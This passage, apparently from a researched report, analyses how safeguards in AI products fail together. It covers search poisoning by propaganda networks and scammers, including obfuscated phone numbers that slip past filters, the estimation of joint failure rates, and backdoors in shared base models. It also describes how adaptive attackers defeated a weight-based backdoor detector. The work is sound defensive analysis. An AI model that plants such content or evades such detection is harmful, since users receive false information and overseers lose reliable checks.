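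NDTV reports that researchers at a medical institute in India made the same mistake, citing the fake papers in a study in a peer-reviewed journal. Their study gave the false condition a second source, which a search tool could wrongly treat as independent confirmation.

### Propaganda and the Pravda network

The longest-running dispute about deliberate contamination concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Because the network had few human readers despite this output, some researchers suspected that its real purpose was to influence search engines and AI models.

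In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of ten chatbots. It tested each chatbot on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three differently worded prompts per claim. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of their 450 responses, and 56 responses (12%) linked to articles from the network.

Alyukov and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a study that the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* published that August. The four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in 5% of responses and referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the source was unreliable or disputed. The researchers concluded that the chatbots used these sites mainly to fill data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have published little about.

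The two audits differ much more on how often chatbots repeated false claims than on how often they referred to the sites, probably partly because of NewsGuard's choice of questions. NewsGuard asked only about claims the network was known to spread, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or imitated someone who wanted to write propaganda. Its 33% figure is a reasonable measure of how chatbots respond to such prompts, but not of how often ordinary users receive Russian propaganda.

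Liu and colleagues' later results fit the data void explanation, since their posts did best on a concept that nobody else had written about. Data voids are still a problem, because someone who wants to mislead several assistants can choose or invent a topic that has no reliable sources. The Pravda network, for example, can invent a local incident.

Similar campaigns have continued. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites across 14 American states that researchers believed was built to sway chatbots' answers about election candidates. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a supposed American think tank whose website published about a hundred pro-Israel reports in nine days. A researcher cited in the article says an advertising firm created the site with nearly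 a million dollars from the Israeli government.

The size of these campaigns is a poor measure of their influence, because articles on a new website might have as little effect as the 40 posts on Liu and colleagues' own site. To detect a shared failure, an auditor would have to ask several chatbots the same questions before and after the articles appeared, and record which ones changed their answers to each question.

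### Fake support numbers

Scammers have the simpler goal of getting an assistant to give out their phone number as a company's customer support line. An investigation by the security company Aurascape, reported by Gizmodo, found such numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* found them in searches for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App support. Some of the scammers targeted people trying to report a fraud they had already suffered.

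In September 2026, three Israeli researchers reported active attacks that used the names of 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), thousands of new posts with false contact details appeared each day on social media and on government and university websites. The scammers wrote the phone numbers with emojis and unusual characters to get past filters, but AI tools could still read them. Callers reached a professional-sounding call centre that charged far more than the real company.

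The posts affected ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, so the contaminated websites were a common cause of failure across companies. The figure of 374 is the number of brands that scammers targeted. It does not show how often each tool gave a false number, or whether two tools gave the same false number in answer to the same question.

Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers fell outside its programme for rewarding reports of security flaws. OpenAI closed their report because it could not reproduce the answers, which vary from one query to the next. A flaw that appears in only some answers can still harm many people. If 50,000 people ask a tool for a company's support number and it gives a scammer's number in 2% of its answers, about 1,000 people will receive the scammer's number.

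Many of the affected companies also declined to act, because nobody had broken into their systems. An airline can correct its own website but cannot control posts on other sites. The website that hosts a post and the company that runs the AI tool can each remove part of the problem, but neither sees all of it.

### Speed and removal

Contaminated search results can affect AI systems much faster than poisoned pretraining data. Doubao cited Liu and colleagues' invented concept on the first day, and ChatGPT and Wenxin started to cite it between the third and fifth days. An attacker can therefore see within a week whether a post works and rewrite it if it does not, whereas someone who poisons a pretraining corpus may have to wait months for a result.

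Corrections can be quick too. NDTV reports that chatbots began to change their answers about bixonimania after Osmanovic Thunström made her experiment public. Search may have helped correct the error as well as spread it, because tools could then find articles about the hoax.

A page can continue to affect AI tools after it is deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted their posts after 11 days, but Doubao and several other tools still cited some of them during the remaining four days of measurement. The tools may have used stored copies or an index that had not yet been updated. Copies on archive sites can last much longer, and Globes reports that AI tools continued to take scammers' phone numbers from them after websites had removed the posts. A crawler may also copy a page before its deletion, so text that contaminated search results only briefly can remain in a training corpus.

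### Fact-checkers that search the same web

Some products check an answer by searching for evidence before the user sees it. If the assistant and the checker search the same index, a false page that misled the assistant may also appear to confirm the answer. Suppose a search returns the page for 2% of questions, and the checker accepts the page's claim half the time when it sees the page. When the assistant repeats the claim, its search has already returned the page, so if the checker's search returns it too, the checker misses the error half the time. Measured across all questions, the checker would accept the false claim only 1% of the time, which makes it look like a stronger safeguard than it is.

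The checker's search may be more likely than the assistant's to return the false page. The patient asked a general question about a painkiller and alcohol, but the checker searches for the specific claim in the answer. If that claim came from a planted page, the page will match the query closely, and accurate pages that never mention the claim may rank lower.

Requiring a second source helps only if someone else wrote it. Thirteen posts about PedoSAT, a technique that did not exist, appeared on five websites within half an hour of a $14 payment, so a checker that counted websites would have found five sources. Checking against a trusted collection would be more likely to expose the fraud, but only if the collection did not contain the same error. If the hospital's assistant and its fact-checker both rely on the folder with the outdated dose, the checker will approve the wrong dose.

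## Estimating common-cause probabilities from this evidence

An analyst can estimate the probability that several safeguards will fail together by counting past incidents, testing all the safeguards on the same attacks, or scoring the product with a checklist. Each method can be misleading, and none works for every kind of shared cause.

### Counting incidents

To turn an incident count into a rate, an analyst has to divide it by the number of systems that could have had an incident. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026. If LiteLLM is one of 50 similar packages and the others had no incidents, the rate is 0.04 per package per year. If it is one of 5,000, the rate is 0.0004. There is no agreed list of similar packages. An analyst who studies LiteLLM because it was attacked will also tend to overestimate the risk for the rest.

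The count is also uncertain. Two incidents in a year are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average of between 0.24 and 7.2 a year.

Counting common-cause failures well takes a lot of work. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations where they knew how many valves and detectors were in use. They discussed the failures with staff and decided which ones had a shared cause. The table covers dangerous failures that no automatic check had detected.

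| Equipment | Number in use | Failures | Failures with a shared cause | New beta factor | Handbook's beta factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 1,120 | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 458 | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 2,239 | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 5,921 | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |

For all seven kinds of equipment in the study, the new beta factor was about two to four times the one in the industry's handbook. Earlier figures had come mostly from expert judgement and the nuclear industry. Installations also varied widely around the averages, from no common-cause failures of a given kind to very many.

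The new beta factors are about half the raw fractions. For shutdown valves, the raw fraction is 24% (68 of 279 failures), while the beta factor is 12%. This is probably because a cause that disables three valves out of twenty leaves most pairs with at least one working valve.

### The alpha-factor estimator

Nuclear analysts can do without a count of exposed systems by comparing failures with each other. For a group of *m* redundant components, let *n<sub>k</sub>* be the number of failure events in which exactly *k* of them failed from the same cause. The estimator, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give it in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, is

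α<sub>*k*</sub> = *n<sub>k</sub>* / (*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n<sub>m</sub>*).

α<sub>2</sub> is the probability that a failure event, once it happens, involves exactly two components. The analyst then combines the alpha factors with a component's overall failure probability, which has to come from another source.

The estimator requires records of both single and joint failures, the size of each group, and a judgement about which failures shared a cause. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) works through an example with emergency diesel generators at American nuclear plants. For pairs of generators, there was one joint failure to start and about 145 single failures, so α<sub>2</sub> is 1/146, or 0.0068. Combining this with earlier data on other equipment raises the estimate to 0.0087. The one joint failure roughly tripled the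 combined estimate, which would otherwise have been 0.0028.

The estimate also depends on how the plants test their generators. If a plant starts both generators at once, each round of tests has one chance to reveal a shared fault. If it tests them on different days, and checks the second whenever the first fails, there are two chances. Degonish found that α<sub>2</sub> changes by a factor of about two depending on which testing schedule is assumed.

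Even the nuclear industry has less and less data on common-cause failures. American plants recorded 32.8 common-cause events a year from 1997 to 2001 but only 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020, and Ma and colleagues expect this decline to make estimation harder. The industry uses 15 years of data for each update, but AI developers replace their models too often to collect that many years of data on one model. Pooling data from different models can hide differences between them. When Ma and colleagues separated nuclear equipment by type, the starting estimates for strainers were two to three times the pooled figure, while those for pumps were 40% to 70% below it.

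A layered AI product's ordinary logs would not contain the counts either. If the input filter blocks a request, the assistant never receives it, so nobody learns whether the assistant would have refused. A tester can avoid this by sending every attack to every safeguard. Suppose that, of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past exactly one of three safeguards, 15 exactly two and 5 all three. Then α<sub>3</sub> is 5/120, or 0.042. But because the tester knows the total number of attacks, they can simply report that all three safeguards failed on 5 in 1,000.

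### Joint testing

If five of 1,000 attacks get past every safeguard, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of joint failure is 0.0016 to 0.0116. If none of *n* attacks gets past every safeguard, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is 0.0037 for 1,000 attacks.

The interval applies only to inputs like those in the test. For Chen's multiple-choice science questions, the upper limit for the all-wrong rate was about 0.03, but for science questions without answer options, the interval was 0.062 to 0.220. The two intervals do not overlap, although both were calculated correctly.

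The formula also assumes that each attack is a separate random draw. Testers often take a few ideas and reword them many times. If the 1,000 attacks are 100 ideas in ten versions each, and the wording hardly matters, the upper limit should be closer to 0.036, the limit for 100 attacks.

Grading can also be a common cause, because one program usually marks every model's answers. If that program wrongly fails every model on a question, the effect is the same as that of a faulty answer key. Chen had to regrade the whole experiment after finding that the first program misread wordy answers, and the correction changed one Llama model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

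### Scored checklists

Without failure data, engineers often get a beta factor from a checklist. The one in IEC 61508 has 37 questions about protective measures. Each "yes" adds points, and a table converts the total into a beta factor. The beta factor ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the part of a safety system that makes decisions, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for the valves or other devices that act on those decisions.

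The checklist fits AI products badly. Twenty of its questions concern physical design, such as whether redundant channels are on separate circuit boards and whether their cables follow separate routes. Two filters could get full marks on both questions and still share a base model. Govardhan Rao notes that a 2024 revision of part of the standard left the method unchanged. He proposes 33 more questions to cover newer technology and matters such as safety culture.

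Rausand and Lundteigen list other complaints: many questions are ambiguous, nobody has explained the scores, and one or two improvements to a design may not change the result. Experts also disagree about whether the checklist's estimates are too high or too low. Govardhan Rao considers them often too high, but the values that Hauge and colleagues found for valves and detectors, 11% to 20%, all exceed the checklist's maximum of 10%. The field data are the better evidence, at least for oil and gas.

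An older checklist, from Humphreys in 1987, uses a partial-beta approach, in which each aspect of a system contributes part of the beta factor. An expert grades eight aspects, including separation, similarity, training and procedures, from *a* (worst) to *e* (best). Each grade has a score, and the beta factor is the total score divided by 50,000. The worst grade for similarity scores 1,750, so it adds 0.035. A system with the worst grade in all eight aspects scores 15,100, which gives a beta factor of 0.30.

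That maximum beta factor is far too low for software. Two identical pumps wear out at different times, so most of their failures are separate, but two copies of a filter that always give the same verdict on the same text will miss the same attacks, so their true beta factor is 1. A checklist is still useful for finding overlooked shared parts, but its score is a poor estimate of how often AI safeguards fail together.

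### Dependence in risk assessments of AI

Some researchers have begun to adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's general method, to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that the method works best when engineers can list the possible failures in advance, which is seldom true of AI. The paper discusses Bayesian networks as a way to represent dependence between events. These diagrams give each event a probability for every combination of the events leading to it, whereas simpler models from cybersecurity often treat such events as independent. But large networks are hard to compute, and experts struggle to supply all the conditional probabilities.

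*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a Bayesian network and fills it with one expert's estimates at a time. Suppose one expert thinks two filters each miss 1% of attacks and another thinks they each miss 9%. Multiplying the average estimates gives a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 that both filters miss an attack. Keeping each expert's estimates together gives (0.01<sup>2</sup> + 0.09<sup>2</sup>) / 2 = 0.0041. Keeping them together is a sensible way to handle disagreement between experts, but it does not add a shared cause that neither expert thought of.

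*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends copulas, formulas that combine separate probabilities into a joint probability, for cases such as correlated failures across AI agents. Chen's results are a reason for caution, because the bell-curve model that underestimated the all-wrong rate on mathematics problems was a copula. A Clayton copula, which allows for more joint failures, still predicted only half the observed rate.

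*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that common risk models record strict logical dependencies but often omit looser ones, such as that between storms and lightning, which can each occur alone but often occur together. There seems to be no published estimate of how often several safeguards fail at once because they share a base model.

### A fault tree with two filters

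The values in this example are invented. An assistant fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests, and an input filter and an output filter each fail on 5%. If the failures were independent, all three would fail on 0.025% of harmful requests (0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00025).

We now add two shared causes to the tree. A flaw in the base model defeats all three safeguards on 0.002 of harmful requests. Both filters run on the same server, and a fault there makes both fail open on 0.001 of requests. The two causes are independent. Ma and colleagues recommend modeling shared causes explicitly like this for digital systems in nuclear plants when one failure can affect several pieces of equipment.

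The overall failure rates stay at 10% and 5%, because a tester who measured them would have included failures from shared causes. The analyst therefore has to work out how often each safeguard fails by itself:

- When the flaw is not involved, the refusals fail on (0.10 − 0.002) / 0.998 = 0.0982 of requests.
- When the flaw is not involved, each filter fails on (0.05 − 0.002) / 0.998 = 0.0481 of requests.
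- When the server is also working, each filter fails on (0.0481 − 0.001) / 0.999 = 0.0471 of requests.

A harmful answer can then get through in three ways, which an OR gate joins.

| How all three safeguards fail | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The base-model flaw defeats them | 0.002 | 0.00200 |
| The server fault disables both filters, and the refusals fail | 0.998 × 0.001 × 0.0982 | 0.00010 |
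| Each fails by itself | 0.998 × 0.999 × 0.0982 × 0.0471<sup>2</sup> | 0.00022 |
| Total | | 0.00232 |

The total is about nine times the figure for independent failures, although shared causes account for only 6% of each filter's failures.

Changing the probability of the flaw, with everything else as before, gives these results:

| Probability of the flaw | Probability that all three fail | Share due to the flaw |
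|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00034 | 0% |
| 0.0002 | 0.00054 | 37% |
| 0.002 | 0.0023 | 86% |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 99% |

The total is most sensitive to the flaw's probability, which is also the least certain number in the tree. Doubling it from 0.002 to 0.004 raises the total by 85%, whereas doubling the server fault's probability raises the total by only 4%.

The three inputs need different methods. The company can estimate the probability of the server fault from its own logs, since it knows how long the filters ran and how long they were down. The last multiplication assumes that the safeguards' ordinary mistakes are independent, and testing the safeguards together can replace it with a measured rate. If the safeguards mostly miss the same difficult attacks, that rate could easily be ten times higher than the multiplied figure and matter as much as the flaw.

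The flaw's probability usually has to come from judgement. Experts tend to report the value they think is most likely, which can be well below the average. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calculates the average as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6, where *m* is the most likely value and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest. If an expert thinks 0.002 is most likely but considers anything from 0.0002 to 0.02 possible, the average is 0.0047, and the total for the tree rises to about 0.005.

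### Planted flaws

Past failure rates are a reasonable guide to how often an accidental flaw, such as a base model's poor grasp of a language, will cause failures, as long as people keep sending similar requests. They are much weaker evidence about a backdoor, because someone chooses when to use the trigger.

Suppose a product received a million harmful requests last year and none got past all three safeguards. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then about 4 in a million. But if the base model contains an unused backdoor, the person who planted it can put the trigger in every request next year and succeed every time. Joint testing can miss common causes in the same way. A tester who sent 40,000 attacks to the safeguards in the fault tree, without the trigger and while the server was working, would expect about nine to succeed. That rate, about 0.0002, would seem to confirm that the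 safeguards fail independently.

The October attack on LiteLLM followed a similar course. The master key was exposed 136 days before the break-in, and an incident count would have shown no problem during that time.

The flaw's probability is the product of the chance *p* that a working backdoor exists and the share *s* of harmful requests that would then contain its trigger. A value of 0.002 could mean that the backdoor certainly exists and one harmful request in 500 uses it, or that there is a 1% chance of a backdoor whose trigger would appear in a fifth of harmful requests. In the first case the company would see occasional failures on a regular basis. In the second it would probably see none, but there would be a small chance of a disaster. Experience with ordinary users is little help in estimating *s*, which depends on what attackers do. Those attackers may include AI systems, which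 *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) warns can themselves exploit vulnerabilities.

For an attacker who knows the trigger, *s* is 1, and the chance of getting past all three safeguards is at least *p*. Inspecting the model gives better evidence about *p* than counting incidents does. If *p* starts at 1% and an inspection that catches 80% of such backdoors finds nothing, *p* falls to about 0.2%. Another year without incidents would lower *p* much less if the attacker was likely to be waiting.

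## Ways to reduce shared failures and what they cost

A company that finds a shared component can replace it in some of its products, or keep it everywhere and examine it more carefully. Researchers have analysed this choice most thoroughly for hiring software. They call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture".

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions

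In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether sharing an algorithm can do harm even if it never breaks down. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than the humans but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

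Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by φ. Let φ be 2 for the humans and 2.2 for the algorithm. The algorithm then puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a human. The table gives the average value of the person each firm hires.

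| Choice of the two firms | Firm with a human evaluator | Firm with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Both use humans | 1.241 | – |
| One uses a human, one the algorithm | 1.227 | 1.282 |
| Both use the algorithm | – | 1.239 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both choose it, each gets 1.239 instead of the 1.241 it would get if both used humans. The algorithm ranks the best candidate last 12.4% of the time, and then neither firm hires that person. Two humans both miss the best candidate only 11.6% of the time, although each is less accurate than the algorithm, because the second human judges the candidates independently.

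Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its competitor is less accurate, because that competitor leaves better people behind.

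The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that, when one firm uses it, the other does equally well using the algorithm or a human. If both firms use the algorithm, each therefore does only as well as a firm that uses a human while its competitor uses the algorithm. By the second condition, that is worse than each would do if both used humans. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, both firms strictly prefer to use it, but they are still worse off than if both used humans.

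The effect depends on what kind of errors the rankings contain. The Mallows model of these errors always meets both conditions, but in Plackett–Luce, another standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by copying its competitor's ranking than by getting an equally accurate one of its own.

The losses in these examples are small, at 0.2% in the table and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples. If φ for the algorithm in the table rose above about 2.22, sharing the algorithm would be better than using two humans.

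Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that any number of firms acting in their own interest get at least half of the best possible total, provided that no candidate has negative value and every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. They find this reassuring, but the guarantee does not hold if a ranking can be systematically wrong, so it offers little assurance about a shared algorithm with a backdoor.

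Other experiments confirm that combining models that make different mistakes can improve results, but a product needs some way to tell which model is right. Chen found a large potential gain from always picking a correct answer when at least one model gives one, but Nogueira and colleagues found only a small gain from majority voting.

### The case for sharing

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, studied a market with many firms, in which applicants also prefer some firms to others. They found that applicants gain on average when firms share an algorithm. An applicant who scores high with one firm then scores high with all of them, so they get offers from every firm and take the one they like most. If firms evaluate applicants separately, a successful applicant may get an offer only from a firm they like less.

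The firms do worse with a shared algorithm. When each firm scores applicants separately, an applicant needs only one score above the bar, so their highest score decides whether they get a job. If there are many firms and extreme errors are rare, the highest score separates strong applicants from weaker ones almost perfectly, even if each firm's scores are inaccurate. A shared algorithm gives each applicant only one score, so a single error can keep a strong applicant from getting any job.

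A blind spot that all filters share lets more attacks through, and nothing makes up for it elsewhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) rejects the objection that a shared hiring algorithm shuts more people out, because the number of jobs is fixed and the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. That argument doesn't apply to safeguards, since attacks don't compete for a fixed number of places.

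Two of Hedden and Raghavan's other arguments do apply to filters. If everyone uses one algorithm, discrimination is easier to detect, because outcomes depend directly on a single ranking instead of on how many rankings interact. Testers could likewise concentrate on one widely used filter. Hedden and Raghavan also propose that everyone use one ensemble of many algorithms, which can match or beat separate algorithms, though they doubt whether it is practical. An ensemble of filters would keep the variety of models but make the software that combines them a new common cause of failure.

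A shared component is also quicker to repair than code copied into each project, as ShadowMQ showed. Carlini and colleagues could protect most downloads of several image datasets by changing one tool. But wide use doesn't guarantee that anyone looks for flaws, and the gradient accumulation error remained in popular software for years. Attackers also have more reason to study a widely used component.

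Sharing makes most sense for actively maintained software that users can patch quickly. Using the same model weights in several layers of one product makes less sense, because a flaw in them can stay hidden for years and fixing it may require retraining.

### Learning different mistakes from one dataset

A company that wants several filters with different weaknesses may have only one dataset to train them on. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when models trained on the same dataset can have different weaknesses. It counts a joint error only if all *k* models get the same input wrong, just as an attack gets past *k* safeguards only if all of them fail to stop it.

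The simplest method is to collect *k* independent samples and train one model on each. If a model gets a particular input wrong with probability *q*, all *k* models do with probability *q*<sup>*k*</sup>, but this method requires *k* times as much data.

Training several models on the same sample cannot fix a gap in the sample. Suppose one example in 1,000 comes from a small group of people, and a company collects 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance (0.999<sup>1000</sup>) that none comes from that group, in which case every model may fail on that group. Reducing this chance to 1% takes about 4,600 examples. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, any training method needs an amount of data that grows with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable probability of a joint error.

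Errors can also come from random choices made during training, in which case retraining on the same data with a new random seed can help. Cohen and colleagues give a condition for this called pointwise replicability. It requires that two models trained with the same seed on different samples give the same answer to any particular input with probability at least 1 − ρ. When ρ is small, the answer depends mainly on the seed rather than the sample, so each new seed gives the model a new chance to be right.

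If *q* is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible samples,

P(all *k* models are wrong) ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With a *q* of 0.05, a ρ of 0.0001 and three models, the limit is 0.0013 for 99% of samples. The limit isn't guaranteed for the other 1%, which could contribute more joint errors than all the rest. A small ρ also requires a lot of data, because the amount needed grows roughly with 1/ρ<sup>2</sup>. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate samples unless a developer needs replicability for another reason.

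Even when the amount of data is fixed, two models trained on separate halves can make fewer joint errors than one model trained on all of it and used twice. The proof of this assumes that the models can learn a perfect rule, which a filter for dangerous requests seldom can.

These theorems apply to classifiers with two possible answers, and they don't cover filters fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Splitting the data also removes only gaps that arise by chance. If a web crawler never visited pages in some language, both halves of the crawl will lack that language. If someone planted 500 poisoned documents in the crawl, each half would contain about 250, which was enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

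### A guard model from another family

Using a guard model with a different base protects against flaws in one set of weights. If one of the two filters in the earlier fault tree were moved to an unaffected base and kept the same miss rate, the probability that both filters fail would drop from 0.0023 to about 0.0004.

The calculation assumes that the filters' other mistakes are independent, but models from different companies often make the same errors, so switching to another model family helps least with these mistakes. Changing the base model also doesn't prevent failures caused by a shared gateway or inference library.

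Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends adding human review, rule-based checks and AI judges with different training histories. It also advises treating unanimous agreement in an unfamiliar situation as a possible warning sign. The institute accepts that diversity may make individual AI agents less consistent or efficient, but it does not measure the benefits or the drawbacks.

The differences that help two filters catch more attacks also make them block more legitimate requests. Suppose that every request must pass both filters, and that each filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests. Together they block 1% if they make the same mistakes, and 2% if their mistakes never overlap.

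### Updates, signatures and inventories

Pinning keeps a product on a version that the company has already tested. A company that waited a week before installing any release would have avoided all the malicious versions of LiteLLM, but it would have received every fix a week late. With ten urgent fixes a year, it would spend up to 70 days running software with flaws that attackers could read about. An exception for urgent fixes shortens this period, but an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

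Pinning software to a version number alone gives weak protection. The attackers who compromised Trivy replaced versions that were already public, so a customer who asked for an old version could receive malicious code. A pin that includes the file's cryptographic hash detects such a replacement, but it doesn't help if the first copy was already malicious. Waiting to install a new release works only if somebody else examines it in the meantime, and it would protect people less if everyone waited through the same week.

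In a staged update, a company installs the new version on a few machines before the rest. This limits the damage from faults with visible symptoms, such as the one that crashed Cloudflare's network. It is much less effective against code that quietly steals credentials, because if the first machine has the same access keys as all the others, the thief can get them from that machine alone.

Signed releases let customers check that software came from the expected source. A signature check could have exposed the March versions of LiteLLM, but not the October one, which carried a genuine signature. Reproducible builds let outsiders compile the published source code and compare the result with the released version. This can reveal tampering during the build, but not malicious code in the source.

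A software bill of materials lists the packages in a product, and an AI version can also list models, datasets and tokenizers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes such lists among the defences against supply chain tampering, along with signatures, dependency scanning and restricted environments for loading models.

The value of an inventory depends on what suppliers know and disclose. A list of packages would have missed the code that SGLang copied from vLLM, and a list of models would miss a renamed base model or a teacher model used in undisclosed distillation. Checking two products for common parts requires both inventories, and competing suppliers may be reluctant to share theirs.

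### Safe file formats and failing closed

A file format that stores only data prevents attacks in which opening a file runs a command. Developers can use safetensors instead of pickle for model weights, and JSON or msgpack for messages between machines. The change takes little work in new projects, but older models and programs may need conversion. It doesn't protect against code that a model's publisher supplies separately and asks users to run. It also doesn't remove backdoors, because they consist of ordinary weights, which any format will store.

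If safeguards fail closed, a crash in a shared library cannot silently remove the protection, but it does make the product unavailable. A filter that is down 0.1% of the time causes almost nine hours of downtime a year. Two such filters on separate servers could cause nearly 18 hours, whereas two on the same server would often go down together and so cause less downtime in total. Removing a shared part protects users better against attacks but interrupts the service more often.

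Failing closed also requires the product to detect the failure. If a faulty filter keeps returning "safe", a company can catch it by regularly sending a request the filter should block and stopping the service if the request gets through.

### Looking for backdoors in fine-tuned weights

A company could keep using a shared base model and inspect what each supplier has changed. Two studies from November 2026 looked for backdoors in fine-tuned weights without running the suspect model, by subtracting the base model's weights and analysing the difference.

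*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly this difference responds to each token. The score is |Δ*Wx*|, where Δ*W* is the change in a weight matrix and *x* is the internal activity the token produces at that matrix's input. The raw scores are of little use because two harmless fine-tuned versions of one model give similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with the average and spread of that token's scores among clean models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

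Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, turns the difference into a one-page list of the tokens it affects most. GPT-6 Astra then compares this list with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The main backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address.

| | Bulut | Khilar |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Gemma 3 270M | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium |
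| Ordinary backdoors | Flagged 40 of 47 (85%) | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 |
| False alarms on clean models | 7 of 320 (2.2%) | 0 of 6 after rescaling the weight changes, 2 of 6 before |
| Further test | Gemma 3 1B: flagged 9 of 9, no false alarms in 27 | Qwen2.5-0.5B: named part of the trigger in 6 of 6 |

Bulut's false-alarm rate of 2.2% is much better established than a rate based on only six models, because finding no false alarms among six is compatible with a true rate as high as 46%. Even a 2.2% rate matters if backdoors are rare. If one update in 100 had a backdoor and Bulut's rates applied, only about 28% of flagged updates would contain one.

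Both methods have serious gaps. Bulut's method flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. When GPT-6 Astra instead read a comparison of the base and fine-tuned models' outputs on six ordinary tasks, it flagged 41 of them and wrongly flagged one of 48 clean adapters. This comparison also found 46 of the 47 backdoors in fully fine-tuned models, so not running the suspect model gave no advantage in accuracy. The weight method also missed all 12 backdoors that changed one character of an address, and 14 of 16 harmful changes of kinds that another AI model had proposed.

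Khilar tested attackers who knew the detection method. One attacker added the detection score to the training objective as a penalty. The method then failed to name the trigger in either of the two designs tested, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Another attacker left the early layers untrained and filled them with noise, which also defeated the method without weakening the backdoor. Bulut did not test such attackers.

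Both methods need a trusted base model, which is their most important limit for common-cause failures. If the base model contains the backdoor, the backdoor is in both the base and fine-tuned weights and cancels out when the inspector subtracts one from the other. Inspection can therefore help a company check a supplier's fine-tuning, but it can't find a flaw that all of a base model's derivatives inherit.

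Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, examine a model's internal activity while it runs. In Qwen3-8B, they found five features that responded to more than one kind of backdoor. Suppressing one of these features reduced the success of one backdoor by 96%, even though they had not used that backdoor to find the feature. Suppressing the same feature reduced the success of a backdoor planted by directly editing the weights by only 42%.

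This approach has worked on larger models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and monitoring such features might help detect when someone uses an unknown trigger. But the researchers found the features by comparing clean models with backdoored ones whose triggers they knew. It is uncertain whether an attacker could train a backdoor to avoid these features.

### Rules on third-party components and concentration

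The EU AI Act deals with suppliers mainly through information sharing. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk AI system and the supplier of a component must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this requirement is meant to let providers meet their obligations under the Act, and that components include models. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 25* notes an exception for open-source suppliers that does not cover general-purpose AI models.

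Parliamentary officials have provisionally agreed that the duty to cooperate should also cover providers of general-purpose models and that breaches could lead to penalties, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*.

Article 25(4) of the Act would help the companies that built the hospital's assistants question their suppliers. It does not give the hospital a right to compare the two companies' components. Article 15 mentions backups as a way to make high-risk systems robust, but it does not require a backup to have different components from the system it replaces.

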